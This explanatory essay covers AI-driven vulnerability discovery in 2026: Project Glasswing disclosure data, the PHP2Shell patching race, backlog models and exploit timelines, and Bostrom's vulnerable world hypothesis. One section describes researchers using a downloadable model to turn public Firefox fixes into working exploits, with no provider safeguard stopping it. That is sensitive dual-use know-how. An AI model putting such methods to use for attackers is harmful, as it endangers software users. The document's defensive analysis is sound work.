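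The size of this effect is uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic chose the participants, which are much larger than most of the Chinese firms. The Chinese firms had their own AI models, so Mosk measures the advantage of Mythos over weaker tools rather than over no AI at all. The Chinese firms also publish under stricter state rules, although Mosk finds no sign that these tightened in 2026. If Mosk allows for a separate jump in February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the effect of Mythos shrinks from about 120% to about 63%. That correction may be too large, because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March.

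Mosk also compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, but only until May, because Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organizations in June. In this comparison, the increase is about 40%. This could be too low, since Anthropic also gave early access to more than 40 organizations it didn't name, which may have included some of the 26.

### A smaller share of a larger number

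Mosk then examines what share of the published vulnerabilities attackers exploited. A zero-day here is a flaw that attackers were already using when it became public.

| Compared with | Outcome | Glasswing firms' rate before launch | Estimated change, in percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | Exploited within one month | 1.42% | −0.92 | Yes |
| Chinese firms | Exploited within three months | 1.73% | −0.78 | No |
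| Chinese firms | Zero-day | 1.20% | −0.85 | Yes |
| Large non-Chinese firms | Exploited within one month | 1.64% | −0.61 | No |
| Large non-Chinese firms | Exploited within three months | 1.89% | −1.24 | Yes |
| Large non-Chinese firms | Zero-day | 1.42% | −0.87 | Yes |

Relative to Chinese firms, the share of vulnerabilities exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, and the chance that a flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70%. Mosk considers the decline suggestive rather than established, because only 13 firms had access. The Chinese comparison is especially weak because attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' vulnerabilities within three months of publication, and evidence of attacks usually appears much later for Chinese products than for American ones.

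The larger problem is that the share of published vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can fall without any reduction in attacks. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 340 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.9%) within three months. If the firms publish three times as many and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls by two thirds, to 0.6%.

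This seems to explain most of the fall in the zero-day share. The Glasswing firms each published an average of 29 vulnerabilities a month in the six months before access and 116 a month afterwards. A fourfold increase would by itself cut the share by three quarters, slightly more than the fall Mosk found. Adding thousands of flaws found by models also lowers the share almost automatically, because defenders learn of many zero-days by detecting an attack, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code usually comes with no attack.

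Mosk therefore also counts the exploited flaws, and finds no significant change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. But there are too few exploited flaws to show much. Mosk's best estimate for zero-days is a fall of 29%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 73% to a rise of 84%, so the data are compatible with a great success for defenders, no effect, or a considerable worsening. The data also include only flaws published by the end of May, so they leave out August, when Google counted 22 zero-days.

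### What remains of the result

The Glasswing firms published roughly 470 additional vulnerabilities a month, and Mosk sees no evidence that attackers used them, before or after publication. The problem with shares does not affect this finding. Publishing so many flaws could have helped attackers a great deal. A standard scoring system rated the new flaws about as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws with public exploit code grew about as fast as the number disclosed. Attackers apparently had more usable flaws than they had time or reason to use.

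This doesn't hold for every flaw that AI finds. Markovic describes one that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did within a week.

It is also unclear how many of the additional flaws attackers already had. If a spy agency held 50 of them and had never used them, or had used them without detection, it would have lost all 50 when users patched, and neither Mosk nor Google would have seen the loss. Defenders hope to close flaws that attackers hold but haven't yet used. Mosk calls this pre-emption and expects it to reduce the *number* of zero-days later, because attackers had developed most of the exploits they used in mid-2026 before the launch. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so a fall of a quarter would mean six fewer in half a year, which could easily happen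 by chance.

Mosk's data have further limits. They record when an attack became public knowledge, which may be long after it began, and the Glasswing firms detect some of the attacks themselves. The data cover only published flaws and don't show whether users installed the fixes. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them still unpublished at the time, so discoveries probably increased much more than disclosures.

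### Outside researchers move on

Independent researchers, who earn money and credit by reporting flaws in other companies' software, did not get Mythos. Mosk follows 7,237 of them who reported at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Researchers were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they seem to have changed targets rather than given up.

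That is good news for neglected software, because attackers have been moving away from the most carefully searched products, and some of the people who used to search those products are now moving the same way. But the shift is small. Mosk identifies 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, and each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. Together that is about 40 fewer flaws a month, less than a tenth of the 470 that the firms added. Some of the decline may also continue a trend from 2025.

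Outsiders as a whole tripled their reports to the Glasswing firms, from 18 to 54 per firm per month, and most of the increase came from people who had no credited finds in 2024. Established researchers may have left because the firms had become better at searching, but many newcomers evidently still found plenty to report.

### What to look for by 2028

If defenders keep searching at the pace of 2026, the three views predict different records:

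| View | Zero-days in heavily searched programs | Flaws that attackers use | Exploit prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws are finite and nearly all can be found | Far fewer than in 2025, perhaps after a temporary rise | Mostly in code written since the last thorough search | Rise until most buyers drop out |
| The supply has no practical end | About as many as in 2025, or more, despite thousands of fixes a year | Often old, and missed by several good searches | Stay level, or fall as searching gets cheaper |
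| Whole classes must go | Fewer only where developers have removed a class | Few memory errors in rewritten products, but many elsewhere | Rise mainly for the rewritten products |

Counts for 2025 can make the first column more precise. SecurityWeek's *Google* counts 25 zero-days in Microsoft's products that year, 11 in Google's and 8 in Apple's, or 44 in all. If AI search removes 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in these products, attackers' flaws are typical of the rest, and few new flaws are added, the three firms should have about 9 to 13 zero-days a year. The number would be higher if attackers saved the flaws that public models miss. For the third view, the relevant number is memory errors' share of all zero-days, which was about 35% in 2025.

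Attackers can also use AI to find flaws. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. If many other attackers do the same, the number of zero-days could increase for a year or two even if flaws are finite, because attackers would be using up the supply faster. A steady count in 2027 would also be weak evidence, since the exploits in RAND's study lasted almost seven years on average and attackers may still be using old stockpiles.

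The age of the flaws would be better evidence than the number of attacks. For open-source programs, researchers can check the code's history to see whether each new zero-day was already there when AI searched the code in 2026. Better detection of attacks would reveal more flaws of both kinds, old and new, so it should not change the proportion of old ones much. But researchers would also have to report the number of old flaws, because if AI-written code adds many new flaws, the old ones will become a smaller share even if defenders haven't closed any.

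## Whether fixes reach users before attackers do

By Google's counts, most of the growth in exploited vulnerabilities in 2026 came from flaws that were already public when attackers first used them, but that defenders had not finished closing. After someone reports a flaw, a maintainer has to check that it is real, a programmer has to write a fix, the project has to release it, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Mosk found that the large vendors in Project Glasswing fixed flaws as fast as before, but most projects have far fewer people.

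### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, the language behind WordPress, runs some 70% of websites (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). On October 21, 2026, PHP's maintainers fixed two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that had been in the language for more than a decade. Someone without an account could use them to run code on a server, but only "under the right conditions" (PHP Foundation, 2026, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*). The share of websites that attackers could have taken over was therefore probably well below 70%.

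Researchers had come across bugs of this kind in 2024, so finding the flaws was not the main difficulty. Whittaker writes that nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif built working exploits with the help of AI. OpenAI said that Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to help identify one of the flaws, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026).

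PHP doesn't have enough people to check the security reports it receives. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors, one of whom must read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) adds that AI tools have brought an influx of reports, many of them about bugs that don't meet PHP's definition of a vulnerability. These bugs are still worth fixing, partly because each fix prevents further reports of the same bug, and the PHP Foundation added a developer for a short period to work on them. If a report takes three hours to check, 20 reports a month take 60 hours and 200 take 600, which is nearly four people's full-time work, even if 190 of the 200 turn out to be harmless.

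The longest delay was in writing the fix. According to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026), the PHP Foundation admitted that it had found one of the two flaws in 2024 and that work on it then stalled for months. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that developers had to agree on a solution by consensus and that few of them had the necessary expertise. This fits Whittaker's explanation, since a team short of specialists will naturally put off a bug that nobody can exploit. Attackers could not exploit the flaw in 2024, but that changed when the tools improved.

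On October 20 the PHP team announced that security fixes would arrive at 14:00 UTC the next day. It didn't describe the flaws and reserved the right to release earlier if details leaked, according to Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. The flaws' identifiers did leak, and the team released the fixes early. Even so, Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on October 17, as InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports. Either somebody had found the flaws independently or details had leaked before the announcement.

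Then operators had to install the fix. InfoQ describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version, and how to check that it was installed. According to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), mass attempts to exploit the flaws began shortly after the release, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The fix was released for PHP 8.2 to 8.5, so operators running older versions presumably had to upgrade to one of those to get it, which can break a website.

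Some operators decided that they couldn't patch in time and switched their sites off. *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in the Netherlands these included the websites of the parliament and the national cyber security centre, and the DigiD login system. The European Patent Office and a Finnish government job site also restricted their services. Taking a server offline protects it, but the people who need it lose the service even though nobody attacked them.

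On October 22 the Dutch centre was investigating the first reports of successful break-ins, all abroad, and said the situation could "rapidly worsen", according to *Cyber security centre warns PHP hacking situation could worsen* (Gore-Langton, 2026). It did not visibly worsen, and by October 30 Whittaker wrote that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. By the test in the first section, defenders lost this race by four days, since attackers were trying the flaws on October 17 and the fix came on October 21. They still largely avoided mass hacks, perhaps because of the special conditions the attack needed, the shutdowns and a lot of hurried patching. A quieter attacker might also have got into some servers unnoticed before October 21.

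### When reports arrive faster than repairs

PHP's maintainers had two flaws to deal with in public that week. Faghani's model covers what happens when there are hundreds. It treats repair as a queue:

*flaws found this month = discovery rate × flaws still hidden*

*backlog at the end of the month = backlog before + real flaws found − flaws fixed*

The team fixes as many flaws as it has capacity for, or the whole backlog if that is smaller. The backlog stays under control in the long run if

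*average number of real flaws arriving per month < average number the team can fix per month*

Faghani calls this the stability condition. A backlog can grow very large for a while and still be stable by this definition.

Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, programmers add 20 a month, and the team can fix 60 a month. If searchers find 2% of the hidden flaws each month, they report 20, the team fixes them all, and the number of hidden flaws stays at 1,000. The team could fix three times as many. Then a new AI model lets searchers find 40% of the hidden flaws each month.

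| Month | Found | Fixed | Waiting for a fix | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 60 | 340 | 620 |
| 2 | 248 | 60 | 528 | 392 |
| 3 | 157 | 60 | 625 | 255 |
| 5 | 69 | 60 | 676 | 124 |
| 12 | 21 | 60 | 468 | 52 |
| 24 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The backlog peaks near 680 in the fifth month and takes about two years to clear. After that, only about 20 flaws arrive each month, because searchers can't keep finding more flaws than programmers add. A reader of Schneier's blog asked in September how long a project would have to work on nothing but security before models stopped finding flaws faster than the team could fix them. The reader thought one to three years would call for a very different response than no foreseeable end. In this example, new finds fall below the team's capacity after five months, and the team spends the rest of the two years clearing the backlog. If the team doubles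 its capacity to 120 fixes a month, the backlog peaks at about 445 and is gone in ten months.

The growing backlog makes the program look worse than it is. The total number of flaws, hidden and known, falls by 40 every month from the start, whereas before the new model it stayed at 1,000. But the unfixed flaws are more dangerous now, because hundreds of them are written down and attackers with a similar model can find most of them too.

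If a team creates flaws faster than it can fix them, the number of unfixed flaws grows however good the search is. With 80 new flaws and 60 fixes a month, it grows by 20 a month. To stop this growth, the team has to fix more flaws or create fewer, for example by using a safe language.

The order in which a team fixes flaws matters nearly as much as how fast it fixes them. Suppose 50 of the original 1,000 flaws are high-leverage vulnerabilities. After five months, searchers have found about 46 of them. A team that always fixes these first has closed all 46, while a team that fixes flaws in the order they were reported has closed about 15. But sorting reports also takes time, and Faghani assumes that people do it worse when they are overloaded. In the simplest version of his formula, the quality of sorting halves when twice as many reports arrive as people can check. An overloaded team therefore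 leaves dangerous flaws open for longer. Faghani did not fit the model to real data, so it shows how a backlog behaves but can't predict how large a real one will be.

### The load in 2026

The number of reports has jumped, but good totals are hard to find. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a social media comment, not an official count, that the year is on pace to add about 100,000 vulnerabilities, or about 270 a day. That is 26% of all those previously recorded. *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck was preparing research that would show discoveries had doubled from a year earlier.

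Part of any such rise may come from changes in what companies publish. Braun and Kerschbaumer note that software makers don't have to request CVEs for flaws they find themselves, and they expect the rules for numbering flaws may change. WeLiveSecurity reports that Microsoft's monthly total rose from 118 CVEs in May to 571 in June, but only 208 of the 571 were in Microsoft's own products. If all of May's were too, flaws in its own products less than doubled, while the total rose almost fivefold. But whose flaws they are makes little difference to an administrator who has to install the updates.

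The effect on developers' time may be a better measure. 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that Firefox's developers now spend 27% of their engineering effort on fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier. If the team is the same size, it has about a fifth less time for everything else. Chrome fixed a record 429 flaws in June. Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, is fairly optimistic and thinks AI is helping his engineers fix flaws before attackers can use them. However, his team has paid staff and free access to the best models, while a volunteer who maintains a compression library in the evenings has no engineers to reassign to security work.

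More bug reports need not lead to more attacks. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said the bugs AI finds can be unusual and hard to exploit, according to EconoTimes. If so, a maintainer could put off fixing many of them. The PHP case is a reason for caution, since one of its flaws was left for two years on roughly that reasoning.

In July the US government set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It could spare maintainers from handling duplicate reports and direct help to shared components that nobody is paid to maintain. But someone still has to write and test each fix. A central collection of unfixed flaws would also be a valuable target for spies, so Gold Eagle will have to be careful about how much it stores.

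### From a public fix to a working exploit

In an open-source project, a fix can reveal the flaw it corrects. People suspected that the Log4j patch did this in 2021, but turning a patch into an attack used to take skill. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI tested whether a model that anyone can download could now do it (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They used GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August, and gave it only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out.

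The model succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, and no provider's safeguards stopped the work. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A user could have lost their saved passwords and files just by visiting the attacker's page.

The $1,000 excludes the cost of building and testing the researchers' setup, which was more than $100,000. Including it brings the average cost per version, over six versions, to at least $17,000. An attacker would have to pay for a similar setup once, but could then attack new versions at the $1,000 price. Even $17,000 is little for an attack on a browser with 200 million users.

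Two results are more encouraging. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second flaw that was not public. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make later attempts harder. The same model also failed against Chrome after the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

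Both browsers now release updates every week, which reduces the time attackers have to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public but before the fix is released. Suppose fixes become public at random times and wait for the next release, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. With a release every four weeks, the attacker has a working exploit for an average of 12 days before the fix comes out. With weekly releases, the average is 1.8 days, or 3 days if the attacker needs only half a day to build the exploit. Real gaps can be longer, because a fix may spend time in a test version first. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would remove this delay before release but is awkward for projects that do all their work in public.

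Keeping source code secret does not make software much safer in the long run. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what Microsoft fixed from Windows updates, and Ament and colleagues expect that open models will be able to do the same.

For most organizations the larger delay comes after the release. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. This used to be less reckless than it sounds. Exploit developers in the RAND study took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit. Faghani's formula for a flaw's exposure is:

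*days exposed = days until the fix is installed − days until an exploit exists*

A company that installs a fix 30 days after a flaw becomes known is exposed for 9 days if attackers take 21 days to build an exploit. If attackers take only one day, the company is exposed for 29 days, about three times as long, even though it patches at the same speed.

### When a rumor is enough

Even a private fix may not stay safe for long. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported in August 2026 that strangers were probing his website about ten minutes after developers had shared a patch for discussion. He wrote that such probing normally took a few days to start, so a release within a week or two had been reasonable (post highlighted by Willison, 2026). He also found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw when they knew only roughly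 what it was about (Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

A hint about a flaw's location is valuable because most of a search is spent looking in the wrong places. Only one of Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD found the 27-year-old crash bug, and someone who knew roughly where to look could have skipped nearly all the others.

Madhavapeddy's experience is only one case, and it involved probing rather than a break-in, but it suggests a problem for *embargoes*, in which a project tells a few trusted parties about a flaw before the public so that they can prepare. If a project tells 50 companies and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking something, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. That risk was tolerable when a leak had to include the details of the flaw to help attackers, but it is much less so if the name of the affected component is enough. The PHP team's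 announcement on October 20 revealed about as little as such an announcement can, and identifiers still leaked within a day.

Willison thinks open-source projects will need new procedures. One of Schneier's readers lists some that Madhavapeddy proposes: developing fixes in private, releasing continuously, and *virtual patching*, in which a company that carries a website's traffic blocks attacks before they reach the server. Virtual patching gives operators time to install the real fix. But whoever writes the blocking rule has to recognize every form of the attack, and an attacker may learn from the rule what to look for.

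### What hurried patching costs

Writing and installing fixes quickly may not be enough, because fixes can be wrong. On November 19, PHP's maintainers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another PHP flaw became public on October 23, two days after the main release, but users had to wait until November 19 for a patch (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Users who installed the October 21 release therefore remained vulnerable for four weeks.

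Faulty fixes slow down the clearing of a backlog:

*monthly fall in total flaws = fixes × (1 − share of fixes that leave or create a flaw) − new flaws from other code*

In the earlier example, 60 fixes and 20 new flaws a month cleared the backlog in two years. If one fix in ten is faulty, clearing it takes about four months longer. If half are faulty, it takes eight years in total, and if two thirds are, the backlog never shrinks. A team that doubles its speed by skipping review could easily lose most of what it gains. The same applies to AI-written patches, which take little effort to produce but still need somebody to check them.

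A patch that removes a flaw can also break something else. WeLiveSecurity's Tony Anscombe fears that companies facing hundreds of updates will either fall behind or install them without testing. In November, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella warned that the large number of flaws found by AI could lead to more outages if companies handle them badly.

How long a company should test an update before installing it depends on how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw it fixes. Suppose an untested update has a 1% chance of taking the company's systems down for a day, testing takes five days, and a successful attack would take the systems down for 20 days. For an ordinary flaw, where the chance of an attack is one in 100,000 per day, skipping the tests causes 0.01 days of downtime on average and waiting causes 0.001 days, so the company should test. If attackers are already trying the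 flaw on everyone and the chance is one in 1,000 per day, waiting causes 0.1 days of downtime on average, and the company should patch at once. Most flaws are ordinary. If AI makes exploits for them much cheaper to develop, more of them will need to be patched at once.

Updating more often raises the risk of an outage. If each update has a 1% chance of causing one, a company that updates monthly has an 11% chance of at least one outage a year, and a company that updates weekly has a 41% chance. The 41% figure is probably too high, because weekly updates are smaller and it is easier to find and undo the change that caused the problem. Companies can also install an update on a few machines first and wait an hour before continuing, which catches the worst failures with little delay.

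### Machines that nobody can patch

Some machines never get the fix. During the PHP emergency, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to check appliances and services that contain PHP, as well as their websites, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026). The owner of such an appliance may not know it contains PHP, and usually can't update it without the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting the device, the flaw remains for as long as the device is in use. Suppose ten million devices share a flaw, and 95% get the fix within a month but the rest never do. Half a million devices would still be vulnerable a year later.

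Owners can replace these devices or use *segmentation* to cut them off from the rest of the network. In Faghani's model, a break-in spreads if each compromised machine compromises more than one other, on average, before defenders contain it. Suppose a machine can reach ten others and has a 20% chance of compromising each. Each machine then compromises two others on average, and the attack grows. If segmentation cuts the chance of spreading by 60%, the average falls to 0.8 and the attack dies out, even though nobody has patched anything.

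His simulation gives less impressive results. It covers 260 connected systems, a few of which are hubs with many links, while discovery runs at eight times its normal rate. Risk here is the share of systems compromised, with important systems counting for more:

| Measure | Risk at the end |
|---|---|
| Links between systems weakened by 60% | 0.828 |
| Repair capacity doubled | 0.657 |
| Both | 0.623 |

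In these results, doubling repair capacity reduced risk much more than segmentation did, and adding segmentation to doubled repair reduced risk by only about 5%. A separate measure of how far the compromise spread shows the same pattern. It was 0.838 with no extra defense, 0.790 with segmentation and 0.587 with doubled repair. These results are the opposite of the claim in Faghani's abstract that, in networks with hubs, segmentation can limit the spread of a break-in more than faster repair does.

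The likely reason is that attackers in the simulation can also break into each system directly through its own unfixed flaws, which weakening the links doesn't prevent. Compromised systems also never recover in the simulation, so even a small risk of direct attack adds up over 70 rounds. Segmentation should work better where attackers can enter in only a few places and defenders remove them quickly. The comparison also depends on how large Faghani made each change, since doubling a repair team and weakening links by 60% could cost very different amounts.

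Segmentation's poor results compared with faster repair don't matter for a device that nobody can patch. Segmentation can also do more for such a device than weaken its links to other machines. If an old controller accepts connections from only one computer in the same building, it still has all its flaws, but an attacker on the internet has to take over that computer first, and the owner can patch that computer.

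## Weak points outside software

A software maker can send one correction to millions of machines and remove the flaw from every machine that installs it. Hardly anything outside software can be fixed this way. A power company can't replace a substation remotely, and nobody can withdraw an invention once people know how it works. People have still tried to list weak points outside software, and government auditors have examined two of those attempts in detail. Weak points are hardest to list in technologies that don't exist yet.

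### Inventions that nobody can recall

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones do some harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball is an invention that would, by default, destroy the civilization that drew it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

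He hypothesizes that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi ...". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or about 1.2 billion today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

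The *semi-anarchic default condition* is roughly the world as it is. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

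He describes four ways in which a technology could devastate such a world:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups can cause it | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that the attacker expects to survive |
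| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody notices before using it | A physics experiment that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet |

Bostrom counts all of these as vulnerabilities, but only some are weak points, where a small input does disproportionate harm. Type 1 is the clearest case. Type 0 also qualifies if a single experiment is enough to cause the harm. A first strike and extreme warming don't qualify, because the first requires a superpower's arsenal and the second requires the combined behavior of billions of people.

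The easy bomb shows why weak points of this kind are much harder to deal with than Log4j. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that glass, metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing, but he couldn't have persuaded many of them without explaining the danger, and each explanation would have spread the dangerous knowledge. If the government had banned nuclear physics, students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. A hint can be enough in software too, as Madhavapeddy found. But his project could release a patch, whereas the easy bomb would be a fact of physics, and closing that weak point would mean removing all the glass or all the batteries from the world.

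Nor could anybody have put the easy bomb on a list before 1933. Experts can miss what matters even with a design in front of them. Before an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and were confident that it would be between 4 and 8. It was 15, because a form of lithium they had expected not to react contributed more than half of the energy from lithium. As with Spectre, everyone had assumed that something didn't matter. Scientists in the same weapons program had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They were right, but an error in that calculation could have been catastrophic.

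### Watching everyone

Bostrom rejects stopping all technological development, which he thinks would be unrealistic and itself catastrophic. He also doubts that reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction would greatly lower the risk from type 1 vulnerabilities. He estimates that halving that number would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%.

Halving the number of people willing to use a new weapon may reduce the risk of devastation by only about 7.5%, because so little is known about future technology. Suppose 10,000 people would use the weapon if they could, and the number of users it takes to devastate civilization is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Devastation is then certain. If only 5,000 people are willing, civilization survives only if devastation takes more than 5,000 users. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 5,000 to 10,000 covers about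 30% of the last of the four tenfold ranges, which gives the 7.5% reduction. This is a strong argument for working on weak points rather than on the people who might exploit them, if anybody can find the weak points.

If nobody can, Bostrom sees two general remedies. One is policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt at mass destruction. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings in real time, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The other remedy is global governance. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country that refused to police its own laboratories would endanger all the others. States also need a way to stop each other from using devastating weapons, and better policing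 at home doesn't provide one.

Bostrom leaves open whether such measures would be good overall, though critics often read him as proposing them. He also considers the hypothesis an open question, and claims only that nobody should be confident it is false.

### What the urn leaves out

The most common objection is that inventions also protect people from other inventions. In the LessWrong forum thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, one reader suggests that each white ball, or beneficial invention, can make the balls still in the urn less dangerous. A century of medical progress, for example, has made a man-made pandemic less of a threat. The order of discovery then matters a great deal, because a weapon that appears after its antidote may not be a black ball.

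*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops this into an argument for faster and broader research. If every black ball has an antidote, drawing several balls at once makes the antidote more likely to come out in time. This is true, but the gain can be small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes out first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, both may come out in the same handful, which raises the chance of having the antidote in time to about 55%.

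Faster research helps more if civilization can survive for a while without the antidote. If the antidote normally arrives 20 years after the weapon, doubling the pace of research cuts the wait to 10 years. But a vaccine still has to be produced and distributed after it is invented, which is the patch gap on a larger scale. If that takes another five years at any pace of research, the dangerous period falls from 25 years to 15, and it starts sooner because the weapon also arrives earlier. Attackers may need to release a pathogen only once, in one place, while defenders have to protect people everywhere.

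The essay also assumes that every catastrophic invention almost certainly has a defense, because useful inventions must vastly outnumber catastrophic ones. But a million useful inventions may include no defense against a nuclear bomb that someone could build at a kitchen table.

Bostrom anticipated part of the objection. He proposes *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he admits that this makes no sense if each ball's color is a complete surprise. He therefore gives the balls textures that hint at their color and ties some of them together with strings. The essay replies that governments would often slow the wrong research. For instance, a ban on a cheaper way of enriching uranium with lasers would stop companies that wanted to make reactor fuel but not North Korea.

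It also argues that a world surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have come closest to devastating civilization so far. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than 10% of the world's population. Bostrom himself says that a world government would be a single point of failure.

Nobody can settle the vulnerable world hypothesis with statistics until somebody invents a technology that by default devastates civilization, or until there is nothing left to invent. Software developers have a milder form of this problem, since a project could fix its last flaw without knowing it, but they can at least search the program they have.

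### 77,069 places to protect

The United States has tried to list its physical weak points. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) identified 160 sites whose loss would seriously harm the whole country. By January 2006 its National Asset Database had 77,069 entries, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006).

Congress had wanted a ranked list, so officials first expanded the 160 sites to 1,849. They then asked the states for more, with hardly any guidance. A second request set thresholds, such as processing more than 225,000 barrels a day for refineries, but also encouraged states to submit anything they thought important. The resulting list included a petting zoo, a bean festival, a donut shop and a casket company. Officials kept them because any site might be a target.

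In the database, 11,018 entries (14%) were marked as nationally significant, 32,631 were marked as not significant, and the rest were still undecided. Indiana had 8,591 entries, more than New York's 5,687. States also counted assets differently. New York entered 739 subway stations separately, while California entered the San Francisco Bay Area's whole rail system as one item. Mozilla's CVE totals were similarly inconsistent in how they counted memory errors.

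Even with its entries cleaned up, the database would have had a more serious problem because it could record sites but not the systems they belonged to. A rail bridge may matter only because another bridge is closed for repairs, and a list of bridges can't show that. Which sites belong on the list also depends on the threat. Florida left out its schools, which seemed unlikely targets for terrorists but serve as shelters in a hurricane.

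DHS replied that critics had misunderstood the database. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, the department described it as an inventory from which officials could produce lists of critical sites, and kept a separate list of about 2,200 such sites. That defense is reasonable, because the inventory resembles a list of all the world's programs more than a list of their flaws. But the short lists had problems too, since officials had ranked the 1,849 sites on the earlier one and later decided that the ranking was unreliable.

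### Thirty substations

Weak points in the electricity grid should be easier to find and close, because so much power passes through so few places. High-voltage transformers make up less than 3% of the transformers in US substations but carry at least 60% of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (2015). About 2,100 of them are in the largest class.

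In early 2013 the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the grid, told his staff to identify the most critical substations and simulate their loss. The press later reported that the staff had found 30, and that losing just nine of them during peak demand could black out the country from coast to coast.

Energy Department officials who reviewed the analysis found that it rested on "highly unlikely assumptions", according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015). The analysis assumed that all the targeted power stations were running at full capacity, every safety system failed, and nobody could restore the lost substations. Even then, the grid would break up into islands that still had power.

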